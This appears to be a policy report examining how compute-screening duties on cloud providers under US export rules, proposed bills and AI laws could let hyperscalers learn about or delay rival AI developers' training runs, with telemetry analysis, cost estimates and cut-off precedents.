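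The hyperscaler can easily explain a refusal of this kind by pointing to the rule, the cost of the application and the penalties, which include up to 20 years in prison for wilful export violations. Export law has no matching penalty for turning away a customer who would have qualified, though competition law might apply.

The same provider could also be too lenient with a valuable customer, for example by accepting few details about who owns it or agreeing too readily that a workload is a recommender system. The knowledge standard limits this, because a provider that avoids obvious questions is still liable. On paper, the law restricts leniency much more than strictness.

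None of this shows that a hyperscaler has misused the rule. At the start of December 2026, the rule was about two weeks old, and most existing services it covers were still within their 90-day periods.

Another part of the rule may strengthen American cloud companies in general. BIS now requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt as long as they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Amazon can therefore expand in Singapore by reporting, while a Singaporean cloud company has to wait for a licence. Smaller American cloud companies are exempt too, so the hyperscalers will still face competition in these markets. But developers renting there, including American ones, may have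 fewer local alternatives if a hyperscaler treats them badly.

### Bills before Congress

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes a perceived gap in BIS's authority to regulate cloud access, which helped the bill pass the House. The November rule avoids this gap by attaching its licences to the chips, while the bill would let Commerce regulate cloud access directly.

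The U.S. House text of the *Remote Access Security Act* defines "remote access" as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location, if Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. This could cover the use of chips in American data centres, which the November rule does not seem to cover. It could also apply to developers from friendly countries. A French AI company, for example, is a foreign person, and Commerce would decide whether its use of the chips was risky enough to regulate.

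The bill lets Commerce write rules requiring providers to identify customers, inspect workloads or file reports, but it doesn't impose those duties itself. Commerce must keep two congressional committees informed about the rules, including their economic effects. The bill has no provisions on providers that compete with the customers they would have to refuse. Its definition also covers access on a "negligent" basis, a lower bar than knowledge, although the standard for criminal guilt stays the same. A provider that could break the law through carelessness would have another reason to turn away doubtful customers.

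Two senators from each party introduced the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) the month before the House vote. In June 2026, the bill's House sponsor, Michael Lawler, filed an amendment to attach the *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) to other legislation. That month, the bill tracker PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Bill Overview* listed the House version as still with the Senate Banking Committee.

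A much more ambitious bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would cover American developers. It would pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the department would monitor frontier systems at every stage of their life. The summary lists no duties for cloud companies, but the penalties would apply to any person or entity that tried to get around the ban, which might include a provider that knowingly hosted a forbidden training run. Cappelletti considers the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

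If the bill passed, the new department would still need a way to find unreported training runs. It could place its own inspectors in data centres or ask the cloud companies, and only the second option would create the conflict of interest.

### European and state AI laws

The European Union's AI Act puts its duties for large general-purpose models on the "provider", meaning the company that develops the model. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 operations in training, or of learning that it will. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, also regulate the developers of the largest models. None of the three laws requires cloud companies to check customers that train models on their machines.

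Under these laws, Google is responsible for Gemini and Anthropic for Claude, and both answer to the same authority under the same rules. This avoids the conflict of interest, but if a developer doesn't report a training run, no independent party has a duty to detect it.

California came close to imposing such a duty in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The bill mainly regulated developers, but one section covered operators of large computing clusters. If a customer used enough computing power to train one of the largest models, the operator would have had to identify the customer, ask about its business purpose, assess whether it intended to train such a model and keep records for the state's attorney general. The operator would also have needed the ability to promptly shut down everything the customer was using to train or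 run models.

SB 1047 covered domestic as well as foreign customers, so Microsoft or Google would have had to ask American rivals about their training plans and keep a mechanism ready to shut down their workloads. A cloud company's duties applied to its customers, so they might not have covered its own AI lab. The lab would have owed the state the bill's separate duties for developers, but no one would have screened its workloads the way a cloud company screens a customer's.

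### Rival American developers and the provider's own lab

The table compares how each measure would treat an American rival and the hyperscaler's own lab.

| Measure | Status | What the cloud company must do | American rival | Cloud company's own lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce proposal, January 2024 | Apparently never completed | Identify foreign customers, report their large training runs, restrict accounts on order | Shows that it is American | Not covered |
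| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | In force | Check ownership; withhold service above the threshold without a licence | Answers ownership questions | Not covered |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House only | Nothing until Commerce writes rules | Not covered unless a foreign person | Not covered unless a foreign person |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed | Identify large customers, assess their plans, be able to shut them down | Fully covered | Developer duties only |
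| EU AI Act, for large models | In force | Nothing as a host | Reports on itself | Reports on itself |

The November rule depends on where a company's parent is based, so it treats an American rival and the hyperscaler's own lab almost alike. The rival still has to answer questions that the lab doesn't. BIS also counts indirect access, which gives a hyperscaler grounds to ask an American developer using its overseas data centres whether the developer passes any capacity on to Chinese companies. The answer could reveal something about the developer's customers, but nothing about how it trains its models.

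For American developers, then, most of the conflict is still hypothetical. It would arise if a government extended the duty from foreign customers to all large customers, as SB 1047 would have done. The hyperscalers would already have much of what they would need to comply, because they are now building ownership checks, capacity counts and cut-off procedures for Chinese customers. Extending these to American developers would take little work, but covering the hyperscalers' own labs would take more, because checking the customer's identity serves no purpose when the customer is the company itself.

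## What could a screening provider learn about a rival's training run?

If a law required cloud companies to verify American developers' training runs, they would need technical evidence, because ownership checks don't show what a customer is running. They already have most of this evidence, since they constantly measure their machines to bill customers and fix faults. A provider that competes with the developer could use these measurements to work out when a training run started, how large it is, how smoothly it is going and roughly when it will end. The measurements don't normally include the code or the training data.

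### What providers already collect

Heim and colleagues sort the data into five tiers, based on privacy policies and conversations with cloud companies. In the table, a node is a single computer in a cluster.

| Tier | Examples | Do providers collect it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Names, billing addresses, IP addresses, login times | Yes |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes |
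| Cluster signals | Power consumption, traffic between nodes | Yes |
| Node signals | How busy each chip's cores and memory are | Some do |
| Code and data | Training program, training data, settings | No |

A screening provider would learn least from identity records, because a company like Google already knows who Anthropic is. Login times and locations might still show which of a developer's offices is working on a project.

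Billing records are useful to a provider that competes with its customer. If a customer reserves 40,000 chips with fast links between them for four months, it is probably planning a large training run, and the first day of the reservation is the earliest date the run can start. Customers can hardly hide the reservation, since the provider supplies the chips. Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster. A large inflow before the start may be training data, and steady internet traffic afterwards suggests the model is answering users.

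A hyperscaler knows much of this about its largest customers years ahead, because it has to build the data centres they will use. A hyperscaler building for Anthropic, for example, knows roughly when Anthropic's next big cluster will be ready. A screening duty would add little to what it knows about the scale of such a customer's plans.

### What network traffic gives away

No single chip can train a frontier model, so developers split the work among many chips in several ways. In data parallelism, groups of chips hold copies of the same model, process different parts of the data and combine their results at the end of each training step. In pipeline parallelism, different machines hold different layers of the model and pass intermediate results from one machine to the next. The two methods produce different traffic, and the provider runs the network that carries it.

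In *LLMPrism*, Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025) showed how much a provider can reconstruct from that traffic. Several of them worked at Huawei Cloud, where customers kept their settings private, so engineers struggled to find out why training jobs slowed down. The team used records that network switches can supply, which show which machines exchanged data, when, and how much.

Their system first groups chips that communicate with each other. From one minute of traffic on a cluster of 2,880 chips, it picked out 19 separate training jobs, a result that the teams running the jobs helped confirm. It then uses transfer sizes to distinguish pipeline transfers, which are all the same size between two chips, from data-parallel exchanges, which break up into flows of different sizes. In five jobs of 1,024 chips each, one minute of traffic was enough to classify every communicating pair correctly.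 Finally, the system uses the pauses between bursts of traffic to find where each training step ends. In a test job on 1,024 chips, the resulting timeline was within 0.3% of the job's own logs.

The system did all this without the customer's code or cooperation. Jiang and colleagues could measure its accuracy only on Huawei's internal jobs, because they couldn't see other customers' true settings. Frontier clusters are also many times larger than those in the study. Still, Huawei Cloud had been using the system in production since October 2024, on a platform that also served partner companies.

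Huawei built the timeline to find faults, but a competitor could use it to infer how a rival's training run is going. If traffic from every chip stops and resumes an hour later, the run has probably crashed and restarted from a saved copy. If the traffic stops after three weeks and a different pattern begins, the developer may have abandoned a design. Once a long run ends and the customer starts moving chips to inference, a release is probably weeks or months away, and a competitor could time its own launch accordingly.

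The volume of traffic might even reveal the model's approximate size, because groups of chips in data parallelism exchange a correction for each weight they share. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. So if a competitor estimated that a run used 10^26 operations on a model with a trillion weights, it could calculate that the developer had trained on about 17 trillion tokens. This estimate would be rough, because many large models use only some of their weights for each token and developers can compress or divide the exchanges.

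### Node signals, code and data

Node signals show a provider how hard each chip is working, and therefore how much useful computation a developer gets from the hardware it rents. Some chips also count operations by numerical precision. These counters could show that a rival had learned to train with 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process than 16-bit numbers but less exact. Heim and colleagues consider such detailed monitoring of an individual customer unusual and think providers would need to describe it explicitly in their terms of service. This monitoring is also hard to do on "bare-metal" machines, where the customer controls all the software.

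A rival would most like to see the code and data, which include the model's design, training data mix and settings. Providers generally design their services so that they can't inspect these. Confidential computing, which isolates code and data in hardware, might one day let a developer prove facts about a run without opening its files. A law that made providers open those files would face legal trouble in the United States. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) argues that compute oversight raises serious constitutional concerns once it requires access to encrypted user data.

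Some of this information can still leak through other tiers. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites tests on H100 servers in which increasing the batch size (the number of examples the model processes in each step) significantly changed power use. A power reading might therefore hint at the batch size, which the developer keeps private.

A provider could also learn about a rival's training run by helping to fix it when it stalls, since the developer may have to show the provider's engineers its logs. *L4* (2025), a study of failed jobs in large-scale training, found that 74.1% of failures occurred during the main training process and that 89.9% of cases required someone to read the logs in detail.

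### How a provider would classify a workload

A regulator doesn't need most of this detail. It mainly needs to know whether a workload is training or something else, and how large it is. Heim and colleagues sketch a process for the first part, workload classification:

1. The provider lists the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently. Most providers specialise, so the list may be short.
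2. It runs or simulates different workloads on each configuration, labels them and records their cluster and node signals. Providers with similar hardware could combine their records.
3. It uses these records to set thresholds for each type of workload, or to train a classifier, a program that learns to recognise the types.
4. When a customer wants one of the listed configurations, the provider verifies who the customer is and asks what it will run.
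5. The provider compares that declaration with the classifier's verdict and investigates further if the classifier is unsure.

A provider should be able to recognise frontier training fairly easily. Heim and colleagues expected such runs in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a nearly constant rate, with regular traffic inside the cluster and little contact with the internet, whereas inference tends to rise and fall with user demand. In six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, commercial providers told the researchers that they often already collected these signals to optimise their services.

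A developer could reveal more by explaining a workload to the provider than the provider learns from classifying it. A provider that detects a training run learns little it couldn't guess from the customer's bill. But a new training method may produce signals the classifier doesn't recognise, and the developer then has to explain the method, or part of it, to the provider. This might happen most often to the developers with the most to hide from competitors.

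### How accurate is classification?

*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) provided early evidence from a university computer. Researchers ran and labelled about 3,400 jobs using ten model architectures for images, language and graphs. Many jobs used several chips, so this produced more than 17,000 separate recordings of GPU activity. Classifiers trained on the data reached 95% accuracy in identifying which architecture was running. That information would interest a competitor more than a regulator checking for large training runs.

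Heim and colleagues doubted that this accuracy would carry over to frontier clusters. The researchers had generated most of the examples themselves, with more uniform software and data than real customers use, and had tested few sizes and types of hardware. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error could lead to a false report to a regulator. The signals also change as developers adopt new algorithms and chips.

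Newer studies address some of these doubts. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips report without slowing the workload, including power, temperature and memory use. They took each reading once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and was almost as accurate with five seconds of readings. When they trained the classifier on one type of data-centre chip and tested it on another, accuracy stayed above 90%.

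The classifier wrongly labelled 3.06% of non-training workloads as training. An operator can lower that figure by requiring stronger evidence before flagging a workload, but then it will miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari expect regulators to want a sensitive setting and providers a cautious one. A screening law would have to specify the setting, or a provider could choose a sensitive one for rivals and a cautious one for its own lab.

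A provider can also classify workloads by their power draw, without any software on the customer's machines. It supplies the electricity even to bare-metal machines, where the customer can lock it out of the software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. From power draw alone, they could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models the classifier hadn't seen. Training stood out mainly at the point in each step when the chip updates the model's weights.

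Neither study came close to frontier scale. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight data-centre chips at once, and the models that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded had only 4 to 21 billion weights. Size may make the task easier, though. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) describes how AI clusters can switch thousands of chips at once between computing, communicating and waiting, which causes rapid swings in power demand. Swings that large should be visible to whoever runs the building. A frontier training run may also stand out because few other workloads keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a constant rate for months.

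Reinforcement learning is harder to recognize as training. Developers use it after the main training to improve a model by having it produce many answers and learn from their scores. Producing the answers is inference, so part of the workload looks like that of a deployed model. A provider that relied on the difference between training and inference could undercount the training.

### How a provider would count operations

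Compute accounting measures a workload's size. The basic formula is

**operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time**

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations it can theoretically complete each second, and utilisation is the share of that speed the workload achieves. A provider can tell from its bills how many chips a customer rented, which type and for how long, but not their utilisation.

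Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. This number of chips looks too high. An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so at 34% utilisation it would complete about 2.6 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, and the run would need about 38,000 chips. Their estimate would be right if utilisation were about 22%.

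The difference would matter if a regulator used the estimate to decide which customers to screen. A developer with 40,000 H100s would be well below a limit of 60,000 chips but could exceed 10^26 operations within the 90 days.

The answer also depends heavily on things the provider can't learn from a bill. This table gives the approximate number of H100s needed to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days. The chip's peak speed is about twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit numbers.

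| Utilisation | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65,000 | 32,000 |
| 34% | 38,000 | 19,000 |
| 50% | 26,000 | 13,000 |

Heim and colleagues distinguish a theoretical estimate, which uses billing data and an assumed utilisation, from an empirical one, which uses measurements such as readings from the chips' own counters, memory traffic or power draw. The theoretical method works well for ruling customers out, because the provider has no reason to look further if a customer couldn't reach the threshold even with every chip at full speed.

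Estimating a run's compute from the number of chips and the rental time works less well near the threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose a rival rents 50,000 H100s for 60 days and trains with 16-bit numbers. At full speed the chips would complete 2.6 × 10^26 operations, so the run passes the threshold only if utilisation exceeds about 39%. The provider has to measure the rival's utilisation to find out whether it does.

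Utilisation is also one of the figures a competitor would most want. A developer that raises it from 34% to 45% gets about a third more training from the same chips, and developers put a lot of engineering work into such gains. A provider that measures compute more precisely therefore learns more about how good its rival's engineers are. A regulator could limit this by accepting the theoretical maximum and treating any customer that could have passed the threshold as if it had. Some developers would then have to report runs that were below the threshold, but their providers would have no reason to measure utilisation.

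### What cloud contracts promise

Before anyone seriously proposed screening, people already worried about what cloud companies learn from their customers. In *Comments on the Business Practices of Cloud Computing Providers*, Vipra and Myers West (2023) told the FTC that these companies' access to data gave them an advantage in AI. They mainly meant data that could train a model, such as YouTube videos and emails. Current contracts protect this kind of data much better than they protect records of a training run.

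AWS promises in its standard Customer Agreement, last updated in June 2026, that it "will not access or use Your Content except as necessary" to run its services or obey the law. AWS's *Data Privacy FAQs* define customer content as the software, data and other material that a customer transfers to AWS for processing or storage, plus the results of that processing. This covers a developer's code, training data and model weights. AWS also prohibits its staff from remotely accessing customer data unless the customer asks, the law requires it, or AWS needs to prevent fraud and abuse.

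The definition excludes account information and items related to managing AWS's resources, such as resource identifiers and usage policies. It doesn't mention chip-hours, power readings or traffic records, but these also seem to fall outside it, because the customer doesn't transfer them to AWS and they aren't results of the customer's computations. If so, the promise about content doesn't cover the signals that reveal a run's schedule, scale and efficiency.

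The agreement's other clauses don't obviously fill this gap. The confidentiality clause requires customers to protect AWS's confidential information but puts no matching obligation on AWS. Another clause preserves each side's right to develop products that compete with the other's. AWS can also freely use any suggestions customers make to it, which could include a developer's advice on running training clusters better.

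These are standard customer terms, and they aren't evidence that AWS passes usage data to the team building its Nova models. A frontier developer can negotiate its own contract and has strong reason to ask for stronger protections. Anthropic hasn't published its cloud contracts, so outsiders can't tell what terms it obtained.

Heim and colleagues consulted the policies of Microsoft, Google, AWS and three smaller clouds. They found that providers typically promise not to look at customers' data without permission unless they need to do so to keep their machines running or the law requires it. Providers use records about customers and their usage more freely. They commonly use these records for billing, improving their services and marketing new ones, and share some with other companies, for example to prevent fraud.

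A screening law would weaken even the promise about content, because that promise has an exception for legal obligations. If the law required AWS to verify what data a model was trained on, AWS could examine the data without breaking its contract. It would have to notify the customer unless the law forbade it. Developers would then depend on legislators, rather than their contracts, to limit what AWS could examine.

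### What a screening duty would add

Providers hold a lot of data that nobody examines for signs of rule-breaking. For example, Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through AWS. This became known only when Reuters journalists reviewed Chinese procurement documents, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology. A screening duty would give providers some new information, but it would mostly give them reasons to keep, combine and study what they already have.

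The new information would come mainly from declarations of purpose, because a provider can already measure what a customer is doing now but not what it plans to do. If a developer had to state in January that it would train a single model with 3 × 10^26 operations from March, the competing provider would know about the run before it began. Egan and Heim earlier proposed asking for purposes only in general terms, which would reveal less. But general answers are harder to check against a classifier, so a regulator that wanted reliable verification would be tempted to demand details.

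Providers would also have to keep records for longer to support accident investigations, since an accident might happen years after a training run. They now set retention periods by business need and existing law. With several years of records, a provider that also develops AI could compare a rival's successive training runs and see how quickly the rival was improving. Heim and colleagues suggest that detailed records stay confidential unless an investigation or court case requires them. This would limit what the government sees, but the provider would still have the records.

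Screening would also require staff whose job is to examine what customers are doing. An engineer repairing a faulty switch has no reason to ask what a customer will release next spring, but a compliance officer would have to gather one customer's bills, traffic, power readings and declarations and judge whether they are consistent. The officer would therefore have a legal reason to compile a file that would be far more useful to a competing lab than the same data scattered across several systems.

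Pooling data across providers could reveal the most. Anthropic divides its work among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, so each sees only part of it. Egan and Heim, and later Heim and colleagues, want providers to exchange information in a way that protects privacy, to catch customers who split a training run between clouds. If the exchange included each customer's total, all of Anthropic's suppliers would learn the size of its whole training programme.

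Providers may not need to share this much, judging by Heim and colleagues' own reasoning. They argue that each new generation of models usually takes about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold were just above the current generation, a developer would have to split its next model among more than ten providers to stay below it everywhere, and few companies have clusters large enough. The researchers also want providers to estimate each customer's rate of computing as well as its running total, so that a developer can't escape notice by switching clouds partway through training. Each provider could send both figures to the regulator, which could add them up across providers without telling any of them what the others had reported.

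## Could screening be used to delay or refuse a rival, and has anything like it happened?

A cloud company with a duty to screen AI developers could use that duty to slow a rival in at least six ways, most of which would look like ordinary caution to outsiders. No documented case shows a large cloud company using a safety or compliance check against a rival's training run. The nearest precedents are cloud companies that cut off customers they didn't compete with, an AI developer that cut off competitors, and banks that turned customers away to avoid trouble with regulators.

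### Six levers, from open to hidden

The most open way to use screening against a rival is to refuse to rent it machines or to end an existing rental. The developer knows what happened and can demand a reason. An honest provider should be able to name the rule and the fact that breaks it, and to show that it would refuse any customer, including its own lab, for the same reason. If two other clouds with the same information accepted the developer, the refusal deserves a closer look.

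An outsider can check whether a refusal was justified only if the rule is specific. Heim and colleagues compare cloud companies with airlines, which must deny boarding in response to specified violations. But their examples of enforcement also include disabling AI systems whose activity is "undesirable". That is a matter of opinion, and the cloud provider would decide whether a rival's model fits the description.

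A suspension pending review is harder to judge because the provider hasn't yet accused anyone. Contracts already give providers wide room to suspend customers. AWS's standard Customer Agreement, for example, has long allowed AWS to suspend a customer immediately on notice if it determines that the customer's use could expose AWS to liability. A law that punished providers for missing violations would create that liability, so an unanswered question about a training run might be enough to justify a suspension. The best evidence of whether the provider acted diligently is a dated record of when it began its review, what its staff did, and when it reached an answer and restored service. A long unexplained delay, such as ten days before anyone opened the file, suggests abuse or carelessness.

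A provider can delay a rival's new run by repeatedly requesting documents, without stopping anything already running. It might ask who funds the developer, then what the model is for, then how the training method works, and withhold approval until each reply arrives. Asking these questions one at a time when they could have been asked together suggests stalling, whereas sending every customer the same list at the start suggests diligence. Questions about training methods give a second reason for suspicion if the law doesn't require the answers, because the provider would want that information as a competitor.

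A rival would find it very hard to prove that a provider had slowed its access to new capacity. When a new generation of chips arrives, a provider could move a rival down the queue by claiming that its compliance file is incomplete. The rival sees only its own delivery date, but an outsider judging whether that date is fair would need every customer's orders, prices and delivery dates, including those of the provider's in-house lab. In *How to Regulate the Cloud*, a Vanderbilt University policy paper, Ramzanali (2025) describes how hyperscalers customise prices through private discounts and credits. A provider that favoured its own lab could therefore say that it had served the best-paying customers first, and few people could check that claim.

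A provider can throttle a workload, or slow it down, for example by limiting its network speed or leaving faulty machines in the cluster. The chips in a training run wait for each other at every step, so a few slow machines can hold back thousands. A 90-day run that loses 10% of its speed takes 100 days. The developer would notice the slowdown in its logs but might blame an ordinary fault. It could compare the measured speed with the contract's specification, or with identical machines at another cloud. A provider that slows a workload for a legitimate inquiry can usually disclose this, unless the authorities have asked for secrecy, so an undisclosed limit would be strong evidence against the provider.

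Finally, a provider could report a rival developer to the state on weak grounds, and the developer might never find out. When American banks report suspicious transactions, the law forbids them to tell the customer and shields them from lawsuits over the report. A screening law modelled on banking might copy both rules. Only the agency that receives the reports could then detect abuse. It could compare how often a provider's reports on rivals and its other reports lead to action, and check whether the provider ever reports its own lab.

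Even an honest provider might report too much. The economist Előd Takáts argued in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) that heavy fines for missed cases push banks to report so many harmless transactions that the reports lose their value. A provider could easily hide a malicious report among so many harmless ones.

### What a two-week pause costs

Suppose a review leaves 50,000 accelerators idle for two weeks. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip-hour, the idle time is worth

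**50,000 × $2.50 × 24 hours × 14 days = $42 million**

If the developer pays only for what it uses, the provider loses the $42 million, minus whatever it earns by renting the machines to someone else. But a developer that has reserved capacity and owes minimum payments, as Anthropic does, pays that money itself unless the contract excuses it during a suspension. Under AWS's standard terms, a suspended customer remains responsible for the fees it incurs during the suspension. If the contract also lets the provider use the idle machines, the provider's own lab could train on hardware that a rival is paying for.

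A large developer could absorb the $42 million in rent. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn, or about $54 million a day. The delayed release would probably cost more than the rent. Anthropic's revenue over the same six months was $16.28 billion, or about $90 million a day. If a new model would have raised revenue by a hypothetical 10%, releasing it two weeks late would cost about $126 million in sales, three times the rent.

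Anthropic is also more firmly committed to its suppliers than its customers are to it. Much of its revenue comes from contracts that let customers reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. If a provider suspended the machines that serve users, rather than those training the next model, customers could start leaving the same day while Anthropic's minimum payments to suppliers continued.

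Throttling can be almost as expensive as a pause. In the example above, the ten extra days would cost $30 million in rent for the same 50,000 chips, even though no one had announced a review.

A developer under review can't easily move its work to another cloud. Ramzanali notes that large datasets take a long time to move and that cloud companies charge customers for moving data out. A developer that expected a two-week review would probably wait, because moving a training run could easily take longer. A provider that wanted to delay a rival would therefore do better to promise an answer soon than to refuse outright.

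### How honest mistakes could cause pauses

A provider could also pause rivals' workloads because its classifier makes mistakes. Suppose it screens 200 large workloads a year, of which 10 break the rules, and its classifier misses 5% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant workloads. On average, it would flag 9.5 of the 10 violations and 9.5 of the 190 compliant workloads, so half of the flagged workloads would be compliant.

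The share of flags that are mistaken rises as violations become rarer. If only 2 of the 200 workloads broke the rules, the classifier would flag both of them and about 10 that didn't. If the provider paused every flagged workload for two weeks, at $42 million each, the 10 mistaken pauses would cost developers about $420 million a year. The provider could avoid most of that cost by having someone investigate before pausing anything, but a provider that fears a penalty may prefer to pause first.

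If each compliant workload has a 5% chance of being falsely flagged in a year, a developer with 20 of them will average one false flag a year. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, and the chance of three or more is about 7.5%. A completely fair provider with 13 such customers would therefore flag about one of them three or more times a year on average, though a rival flagged that often might reasonably suspect hostility.

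This calculation optimistically assumes that the classifier's mistakes are independent. If it wrongly flags a developer's new training method once, it will probably do so every time. Ten false flags in a row could therefore mean either that the provider is hostile or that the developer is using a method the classifier can't identify correctly.

Even if the classifier's error rates are the same for the provider's in-house lab and a rival, the rival's workloads might be paused for longer. An engineer at the in-house lab can explain a flagged workload to a colleague that afternoon, while a rival's lawyers may need a week to decide how much to tell a competitor. An outsider looking for bias should therefore compare how long each customer waited as well as how often the provider flagged it. The outsider should also examine the in-house lab's short waits, because they could mean that nobody checked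 the explanation.

### When companies have cut customers off

The table compares four cut-offs with the exit terms between SpaceX and Anthropic, which neither side has used.

| Case | What the supplier saw | Stated ground | Notice | Recourse | Did they compete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Parler, 2021 | Public posts | Incitement to violence, against AWS's terms | About a day, after weeks of complaints | Lawsuit; judge declined to restore service | No |
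| Microsoft and an Israeli military unit, 2025 | Press reports and its own business records | Mass surveillance of civilians, against its terms | Not public | None public | No |
| Anthropic and Windsurf, 2025 | Reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf | Reluctance to supply OpenAI; scarce capacity | Less than five days, according to Windsurf | Other routes to the same models | Yes |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI's use of its coding tools | Breach of a ban on building competing products | Not public | None public; access for safety tests continued | Yes |
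| SpaceX and Anthropic, 2026 | Not applicable | None needed | 90 days, after initial periods | None in the published terms | Yes |

Parler was a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. Three days after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, AWS told Parler that it would suspend its account the following night, citing 98 posts that it said encouraged violence. Parler sued, claiming that AWS had conspired with Twitter, which was also an AWS customer and was Parler's much larger competitor. Within two weeks Judge Barbara Rothstein declined to order AWS to restore the service. She found little evidence of a conspiracy, and she read the contract as allowing an immediate suspension even though another clause gave customers 30 days to fix a breach.

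Parler returned on another host in mid-February. A developer in the middle of a training run would find it much harder to move, and would lose the $42 million in the example even if a court ruled in two weeks. Anyone could judge AWS's stated reason because Parler's posts were public, but outsiders can't look up a rival's power readings or network traffic.

Microsoft's case comes closer to what a screening provider would do. In August 2025 the *Guardian* and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The next month Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said Microsoft had reviewed its own business records, without opening the customer's files, and found support for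 parts of the reporting, including the use of storage in the Netherlands.

But Microsoft acted only after journalists had told it what to look for. A screening provider would often have to decide without such help.

Anthropic has cut off customers that competed with it, but it was supplying them with models, not computing power. In June 2025 Varun Mohan, the chief executive of the coding company Windsurf, said that Anthropic had withdrawn nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for several Claude models. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic was short of computing capacity. The purchase fell through, the AI company Cognition bought Windsurf in July, and Windsurf regained its access.

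Around the end of that July, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's own access to Claude. It told *Wired* that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools, and its terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard industry practice.

Both decisions were openly commercial. They show that an AI company will cut off a competitor at short notice when it is free to do so, and that it doesn't need a safety argument. A supplier that had promised to serve its rivals, or was legally required to, would have more reason to look for a safety argument.

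### SpaceX's right to take its machines back

SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic are the only ones in the table that cover computing power for a rival frontier developer. After the companies announced the deal in May 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that SpaceX would serve AI companies taking the right steps to make AI good for humanity. He added that the company reserved the right to "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity". The software developer and blogger Willison pointed out that Musk himself would presumably decide what counted as harm, and called this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic.

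If Musk's condition were binding, a competitor could stop a rival on a safety ground it had defined itself. But Fortune (2026) noted that the condition was missing from the official press release, and the terms the two companies have since disclosed mention only an ordinary exit on 90 days' notice. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the terms SpaceX published in June would have let either side give notice from about August 2026, but by October the companies had amended the agreements and pushed the earliest notice back to early 2027. Anthropic gained several months of security and agreed to pay about two and a half times as much per month once all the capacity is running.

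Musk gave another reason for the short term in a post quoted in Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic's $45B AI Compute Deal*. He said SpaceX had asked for it and might need the machines back if computing power became very scarce, though he promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp". Cape Fear Advisors report that a few days later, SpaceX's lawyers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed" to other customers or used for SpaceX's own models.

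SpaceX could very quickly use the machines Anthropic rents for a competing product. In a passage of its prospectus quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX said that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II, one of the two sites where Anthropic rents capacity. SpaceX could therefore send Anthropic a notice because of a real worry about safety, a shortage of machines or a wish to slow Claude, and outsiders would have little evidence of which reason applied.

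Ninety days is also a short time to replace a cluster. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of its prospectus, puts the industry benchmark for bringing a new 100-megawatt data centre online at about two years. SpaceX's own fastest time for a first cluster was 91 days. Anthropic's original announcement covered more than 300 megawatts at the first Colossus site alone. Anthropic could rent existing machines instead of building new ones, but only if someone had enough available.

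### Why the lack of a documented case proves little

If a hyperscaler had openly stopped a rival's training run on safety grounds, the news would probably have come out quickly, as it did with Windsurf, but slow allocation, throttling or a weak report to the state could easily have gone unnoticed.

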